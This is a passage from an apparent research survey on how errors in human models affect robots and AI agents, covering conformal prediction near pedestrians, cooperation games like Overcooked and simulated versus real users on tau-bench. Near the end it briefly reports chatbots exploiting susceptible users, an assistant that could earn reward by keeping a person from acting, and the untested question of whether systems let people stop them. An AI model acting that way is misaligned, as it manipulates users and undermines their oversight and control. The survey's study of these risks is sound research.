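| Calibrated repeatedly, with a retrained predictor | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97% | 7.1% | 0% | 97% |

Calibrating only once made the radius much too large with two vehicles, and some trips ended in deadlock. With three vehicles the radius was too small, and four times as many positions as allowed fell outside the region. A designer therefore can't fix the problem by always making the radius a little larger or always making it a little smaller. Repeated calibration without retraining slightly missed the 10 percent target, and the radius began changing again when the researchers continued past their original stopping point.

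While the radius is still settling, people encounter a robot whose guarantee does not yet apply. The 2025 method from Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues is designed to protect them after every update. If q is the radius that the latest data require and D is the largest change the next plan makes to the robot's controls, the next radius must be at least

q + L·D

where L limits how far such a change can shift a person's path. The next plan depends on the next radius, so the method has to find both together. Suppose the current radius r is 2 meters, the data require only 1 meter, and each meter of change in the radius can shift people's paths by at most κ = 0.5 meters. The next radius is then

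(q + κ·r) / (1 + κ) = (1 + 0.5·2) / 1.5 = 1.33 meters

The robot gives up a third of a meter of the possible reduction, to allow for how people might react to its bolder plan.

A simulation with a car and a pedestrian used a predictor designed to ignore the pedestrian's tendency to move away from the car. The region's radius settled at about 0.78 meters, and the region kept covering at least 90 percent of paths, as intended. With a radius of 0.54 meters from a single calibration, coverage fell to nearly zero. Recalibrating without the allowance for reactions also produced coverage near zero in the early rounds, though it recovered later. In a second simulation with six quadcopters, no collisions occurred under any method, because the other quadcopters had learned to keep clear. Losing coverage means the certificate no longer applies, but it does not necessarily lead to a crash.

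This guarantee replaces a full human model with a limit on how strongly people react, and the designer has to justify that limit. A small change in the robot's plan must cause only a proportionally small change in a person's path, but a pedestrian may switch from crossing to waiting because a car is going slightly faster. The method also needs an initial radius that is already safe. The car simulation used 1,000 runs for each update, which would be hard to collect on a real street. Each update had up to a 5 percent chance of producing an invalid radius, so over 20 updates the theorem can't rule out that at least one fails.

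### Simulated people and other safeguards

A robot could avoid experimenting on people by simulating their reactions. In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the robot makes a plan, simulates a crowd responding to it, sets the radius from the simulated errors and plans again. With ten people, the radius covered 93 percent of their predicted paths, compared with 85 percent for a radius calibrated without the robot present. Both figures exceeded the promised minimum of 75 percent. With either method, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 98 or 99 percent of trials.

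The simulated people and the crowd in the test followed the same rule for avoiding collisions, so the robot had an almost perfect human model. Huang and colleagues expect a larger gap with real people. Their collision theorem is also much weaker than the coverage figures suggest. It guarantees safety with a probability of at least 1 − α·N·T, where N is the number of people and T is the number of time steps. With their settings of α = 0.05, N = 10 and T = 5, this lower bound is −1.5, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A 90 percent guarantee would require α = 0.002 and a much larger radius.

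Other methods reweight the old data or weaken the guarantee. Designers can give more weight to past encounters that resemble those the new plan will produce, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these weights are hard to calculate in complex situations. Adaptive conformal prediction widens the radius after errors and narrows it after successes. This controls the average error rate over a long period, but a robot could meet a 90 percent target while making most of its errors in crowded moments, when they are dangerous.

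People's behavior can also change for reasons unrelated to the robot. *When Environments Shift* (2026) considers changes in traffic density, road visibility and social norms, and measures how much the new behavior differs from the calibration data. A planner can allow for a shift of a given size, but someone has to choose that size before seeing the new behavior.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends this approach, which allows for reactions after each update, to teams of robots. A designer can require, for instance, that at least four of five robots keep their tracking errors within bounds throughout a mission. The method allows the robots to influence one another during the mission because it calibrates on whole missions instead of treating each robot as a separate observation. It still needs a limit on how much a new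 margin can change the errors. Designers can derive this limit for robots from their control software and physics, but they would have to estimate it from behavior for pedestrians and drivers.

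## How robustness to human-model error has been tested

A theorem about a wrong human model describes what could happen to anyone who fits its assumptions, whereas an experiment shows what happened with particular people, real or simulated. In the least realistic experiments, researchers simulate a person, gradually strengthen that person's bias and record how the system's errors grow.

### Strengthening one bias at a time

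Hong and colleagues used this design to check their bound, which relates the error in an inferred reward to the error in the human model. In the first test, a simulated person crosses a small grid with lava on it. The goal is worth 3 points, and a nearer stopping place is worth 1. Moves go in an unintended direction 30 percent of the time. One version of the person underestimates this risk and is too willing to head for the distant goal, while another is short-sighted and too willing to settle for the stopping place. The learner isn't told what the goal is worth and estimates it by assuming the person is noisy but unbiased.

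On all three grids, the error in the inferred reward grew with the difference between real and assumed behavior, starting small and without any sudden jump. The strength of the bias predicted the error less well. Misjudging the risk distorted the reward more on one grid than on the others, but it also changed the person's behavior more there. The learner considered only values from 1 to 4, so it could never overestimate the goal's value by more than 1 point or underestimate it by more than 2. These limits may explain some of the smoothness.

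The second test used Lunar Lander, a computer game in which a pilot uses thrusters to land a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to work out where the pad was from how the pilot flew. One simulated pilot misjudged how strongly the thrusters push, and another had not finished learning to fly. The errors again grew gradually.

To test a more realistic bias, the researchers collected flights from 10 people and trained a policy to imitate them. These pilots tended to compensate too little for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then built a series of human models, each acting like the imitated pilots with probability α and like a near-perfect pilot the rest of the time. As α rose, the learner's estimate of the pad's position became steadily more accurate.

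This is encouraging, but the test corrected the wrong model in an unusually safe way, by mixing in the true policy. Every mixture gives each action at least α times its true probability, so the KL divergence can't exceed ln(1/α), which is about 0.11 when α is 0.9. Someone improving a model of human behavior can't do this, because they don't yet know the true policy. Their successive models could be nearly right on average and still badly wrong about a few actions.

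The learner also estimated only one number in each test, so the results for short-sighted people don't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem about errors in the discount rate.

### Breaking the assumptions of a health coach

Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, tested a system that uses its human model to decide how to influence a person to keep up a course of physical therapy. At each step the system can do nothing, prompt the person to imagine the future, or make the exercise feel less of a burden, for example by awarding a badge. Imagining the future makes the person briefly less short-sighted. The system is penalized for each prompt or badge.

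A real app would have only tens or hundreds of interactions to learn about each user, so the human model is very simple. In the model, the person moves along a line toward recovery and exercises whenever the discounted benefit outweighs the effort.

Such a model can be wrong about a person without making the system's plan worse. Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best plan under their model divides the line into at most three stretches. Far from the goal, helping is impossible or not worthwhile. In the middle, a prompt or a badge gets the person to exercise. Near the goal, they exercise anyway. If the best plan for a more complicated person has the same form, some version of the simple model leads to that plan. For example, the system can treat a prompt that backfires as one that has no effect, because it should not use the prompt in either case.

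The researchers simulated people whom the proof doesn't cover. Each test broke one assumption, by a small or large amount, for 200 people. The table compares the simple model with the best of five alternatives, which included learning by trial and error and always intervening in the same way. It shows the system's average score on the sixth attempt. Scores closer to zero are better.

| What differs from the simple model | Small error: simple model | Small error: best alternative | Large error: simple model | Large error: best alternative |
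|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's discounting varies from step to step | −7.8 | −15.8 | −20.7 | −21.2 |
| The person makes Boltzmann-style errors (β = 20 or 5) | −7.2 | −16.0 | −24.3 | −23.4 |
| The burden of exercising varies from step to step | −14.5 | −14.4 | −36.0 | −33.4 |
| The system misjudges how close the person is to quitting | −10.1 | −15.6 | −27.3 | −24.5 |
| The system misjudges how far the person is from the goal | −21.2 | −15.6 | −35.8 | −24.5 |

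The simple model did best in at least 9 of the 12 tests when errors were small, and had the higher average in 7 when they were large. Misjudging the distance to the goal did the most harm relative to the alternatives. When the burden varied, even a system that knew everything about the person scored poorly, so the human model contributed little to the low scores there.

A designer could use these results to decide what to measure carefully, in this case a patient's progress. The results don't show how much error a real coach could tolerate. The researchers left out simulated people whom even a perfectly informed system could not help, and they tested no real patients. They also never broke two assumptions at once, although errors that are harmless separately could do damage together.

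### Training with one human model and testing with others

A system may do well with the human model it trained on because it has learned that model's quirks. Researchers can check for this by pairing the system with models it did not train with, as in the bandit experiments where each robot played with every kind of learner. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their Minecraft assistant this way, using eight models of the builder.

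Two of the models build the house as efficiently as they can, though one makes roughly Boltzmann-style errors. Three imitate recorded play, and three combine imitation with planning. The researchers scored each model's predictions of real people by cross entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action the person took. Lower scores are better, and a model that spread its probability evenly over the game's roughly 20,000 actions would score about 10.

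| Model of the builder | Cross entropy, people building alone | House finished after 5 minutes | House finished after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient, with Boltzmann-style slips | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Efficient, using search | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Best imitation model | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| The same data, with planning added | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The Boltzmann-style model predicted people worse than random guessing would, because it gave tiny probabilities to much of what they did. The table covers only one noise level, so a lower β might have helped. The imitation model's 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of 15 percent for the person's next action.

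Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated over a whole game, and in the first five minutes it finished less than half as much as people did. Adding planning made the predictions slightly worse but brought the pace much closer to that of people. Choosing a human model by predictive accuracy alone would therefore have favored pure imitation, even though it built too slowly.

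The researchers trained one assistant with each model and then paired every assistant with all eight models, for 100 games per pair. Assistants trained with the planning-and-imitation models did best overall, and those trained with the two efficient builders did worst. This is good evidence against assuming that people play this game rationally or nearly so. Success across all eight models is weaker evidence that an assistant will suit real people, because six of the models learned from the same 18 games played by five people.

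Sixteen people then built the same house once for practice, once alone and once with each of three assistants. They rated the assistant trained with the best planning-and-imitation model 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation, with no assistance game, and 4.0 for an expert human player. Participants were impressed that the assistant rated 3.1 learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the others.

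No participant worked with an assistant trained on an efficient builder, so the study can't show how much a worse human model would have hurt their results.

### Partners in a cooking game

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, had already compared human models with real people in a simpler setting. They explain why a program that beats people at competitive games may be a poor partner in cooperative ones. In a competitive game, a program that plans for its opponent's best move can only gain if the opponent makes a mistake. In their example, it expects 3 points and gets 7. In a cooperative game, it is risky to assume that the other player will play perfectly. The program chooses a move that would earn 8 points if its partner responded perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1.

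Their test was a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen, fill a pot with three onions and deliver the soup for points. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and split the recordings in two. They trained one imitation model on the first half, for agents to practice with, and another on the second half, to stand in for a person during testing. They also trained an agent with the second model. The gap between this agent's score and the others' scores directly measures how much an inexact human model reduces performance.

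Agents trained only with copies of themselves scored very well together but much worse with the stand-in, and they struggled to match an agent that simply imitated people. An agent trained with the first imitation model did considerably better, and its scores came closer to those of the agent that knew the stand-in. A planning program was less tolerant of error. It did well when given the stand-in's exact policy, but when given the other imitation model it could do much worse because the players got stuck.

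The pattern was the same with real people in most kitchens, though weaker. The imitation model predicted real people much less accurately than it predicted the stand-in, but practicing with the model still made the agent a better partner. A rough human model can therefore be useful, at least for a system that learns by practice and can react to what its partner does.

Later researchers tried to cover more kinds of people by having each agent practice with many simulated partners, but those partners may all leave out the same behavior. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen in which tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. Every practice partner tried to maximize the score, so none made tomato soup. When the agent met a person who disliked onions and collected only tomatoes, it spoiled their soup. More partners of the same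 kind would not have helped, because the agent needed practice with someone who wanted something other than the highest score.

The kitchen is another source of error. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study cooperation with new partners, and report that almost all test agents in the same kitchens used for training. They trained their own agent with varied partners in thousands of generated kitchens and held out the standard kitchens for testing. The agent also learned to predict what would happen next, which requires anticipating its partner's actions.

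Seventy-three people played with this agent and five others in two of the standard kitchens. The new agent had the highest average score, although four of its rivals had trained in those same kitchens. People also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. One rival had trained in varied kitchens but without varied partners, and it scored lower with people, so varied kitchens alone were not enough to match the new agent. But the human study included no version of the new agent without the prediction component, so its results don't separate the effect of that component from that of the partners.

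Training with more varied partners does not necessarily produce a better agent. Zhang and colleagues compared four groups of practice partners by measuring how differently the partners in each group behaved in the same situation. The partners used to train their own agent were the least varied on average, yet that agent did better with people than the one trained with the most varied group.

The new agent predicted a person's movements more accurately when the pair was scoring well. This may be because skilled players are easier to predict. If so, the agent's human model is least accurate for beginners, who may need the most help.

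Other recent experiments vary the partners or the measurements. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) separates tests with familiar kinds of partner from tests with unfamiliar playing styles, since an overall average would hide the difference. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people generally scored lower with the agents than the agents did with one another. That study also counts collisions between the person and the agent per soup delivered. This measure picks up failures that the score misses, because two pairs can deliver the same number of soups even if the person in one pair keeps having to step aside.

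In all these games, the agent knows how the pair earns points. A high score therefore shows that the agent can cope with unexpected actions, but not that it could infer an unfamiliar goal. The tomato soup example shows how that inference can go wrong.

### Simulated users compared with real ones

Researchers who test chatbots and AI agents often have a language model play the user. This simulated user is itself a model of human behavior, so its errors affect the test results. Two 2026 studies measured those errors by replacing the simulated user with people. Both used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests and a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to a database.

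In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the same customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. The same agent served them all, and it succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models, reaching 77.8 percent with the easiest.

The simulated customers were too cooperative. When GPT‑4o played the customer, 1 percent of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29 percent of people's messages, and it was polite about three times as often. Simulated customers also tended to give more information at once and complain less when something went wrong. In one task, which involved returning an air purifier, the simulated customer finished in three turns with complete, courteous sentences. The real customer took eight because they could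 not identify the order and gave details only when the agent asked.

Four language models specially trained to behave like users erred in the other direction, and the agent did worse with them than with people. These models did not resemble real customers more closely in other respects, so Zhou and colleagues attribute the agent's worse results to the models' trouble following the tasks rather than to greater realism.

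The gap was also hard to close with instructions. The researchers told one language model to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. Its politeness moved closer to the human level, but it expressed too much uncertainty and no more emotion than before. On 50 tasks, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale, and its success rates matched theirs less closely.

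The human figures are also limited because participants were acting out someone else's request and all lived in the United States. A language model screened the conversations for adequate role-playing, which may have removed some of the more difficult customers.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the direction of the error depends on how hard the task is. They chose 18 retail tasks at six levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks the agent failed in all five attempts with a simulated customer to tasks it completed in all five. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8 percent of the time on the tasks it had always failed in simulation. On tasks with a 60 percent success rate in simulation, it succeeded 39 percent of the time.

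Part of the first gap comes from how the researchers selected the tasks. A task with a 10 percent success rate will still fail five times in a row 59 percent of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks were probably only difficult. This makes the size of the gap at the extremes hard to interpret.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. The six difficulty levels have an average success rate of 50 percent by design, and speakers of Standard American English averaged 50.6 percent. At individual levels, the two rates differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points, so comparing only the overall averages would make the simulation look almost perfect when it was not.

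For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the average error was 20.3 points and the agent succeeded only 39.4 percent of the time. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1 percent of the time for the first group and 33.4 percent for the second. A test with one standard simulated customer would not show this difference.

An agent's measured success rate also depends on which language model plays the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model on the full set of retail tasks, the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 percent. A difference that large between two agents could be mistaken for real progress.

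Language models can also misrepresent people when they judge an agent's work in their place. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT‑5.1 rated the agent's overall performance higher than people did, by 18 percent of the scale. The automatic database check also disagreed with people, who considered the task a success in 70.6 percent of the conversations it marked as failures, and a failure or only a partial success in 33 percent of those it marked as successes. A developer could therefore train an agent toward the wrong result even with perfectly realistic simulated customers.

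### Failures these tests would miss

A worst-case theorem states that the system fails for some combination of person and reward. Testing a sample of people can't refute it, because the sample may not include that combination. A small study can miss even fairly common failures. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained exploited only susceptible users, who made up 2 percent of all users in one test. If 2 percent of real people were susceptible to some fault, a study of 16 randomly chosen people would include none of them 72 percent of the time, and a study of 73 would include none 23 percent of the time.

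Researchers can deliberately search for difficult partners. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) does this during training with computer-generated partners, then tests the agents with 40 people in two of the hardest kitchens. The search brings this closer to a worst-case test, but it covers only the kinds of partner that the generator can produce.

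Simulated people also tend to share the assumptions of the system they are testing. Most of the simulated patients in the physical-therapy experiments were variations on the coach's human model. The overlap is harder to see with language models. When GPT‑4o played both the agent and the customer, the success rate varied less from run to run than with any other simulated customer. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that this may be because the agent and customer were so closely matched. Such consistent results could make a test seem more accurate than it is.

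The largest gap is that none of these experiments tests whether the system would let a person stop it. Most record scores, completed tasks or ratings of helpfulness instead. In the original version of Overcooked, a player can move, wait or handle an object, but cannot switch the other cook off. The health coach loses points whenever a patient gives up, even if the patient has good reasons to stop.

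A measure of helpfulness can improve as the person loses control. Laidlaw and colleagues measured helpfulness by how few blocks people had to place or break. In one version of training, they rewarded the assistant only for its own building. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might get more reward by doing the work itself and preventing the person from acting. The person would then place and break fewer blocks, just as they do when the assistant is helpful.

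Ratings of frustration and interference, and counts of collisions, come closer to measuring harm. Researchers would need a different experiment to test the off-switch game's predictions. Real people would sometimes stop the system by mistake, and the researchers would vary the system's estimate of how reliable those people are.
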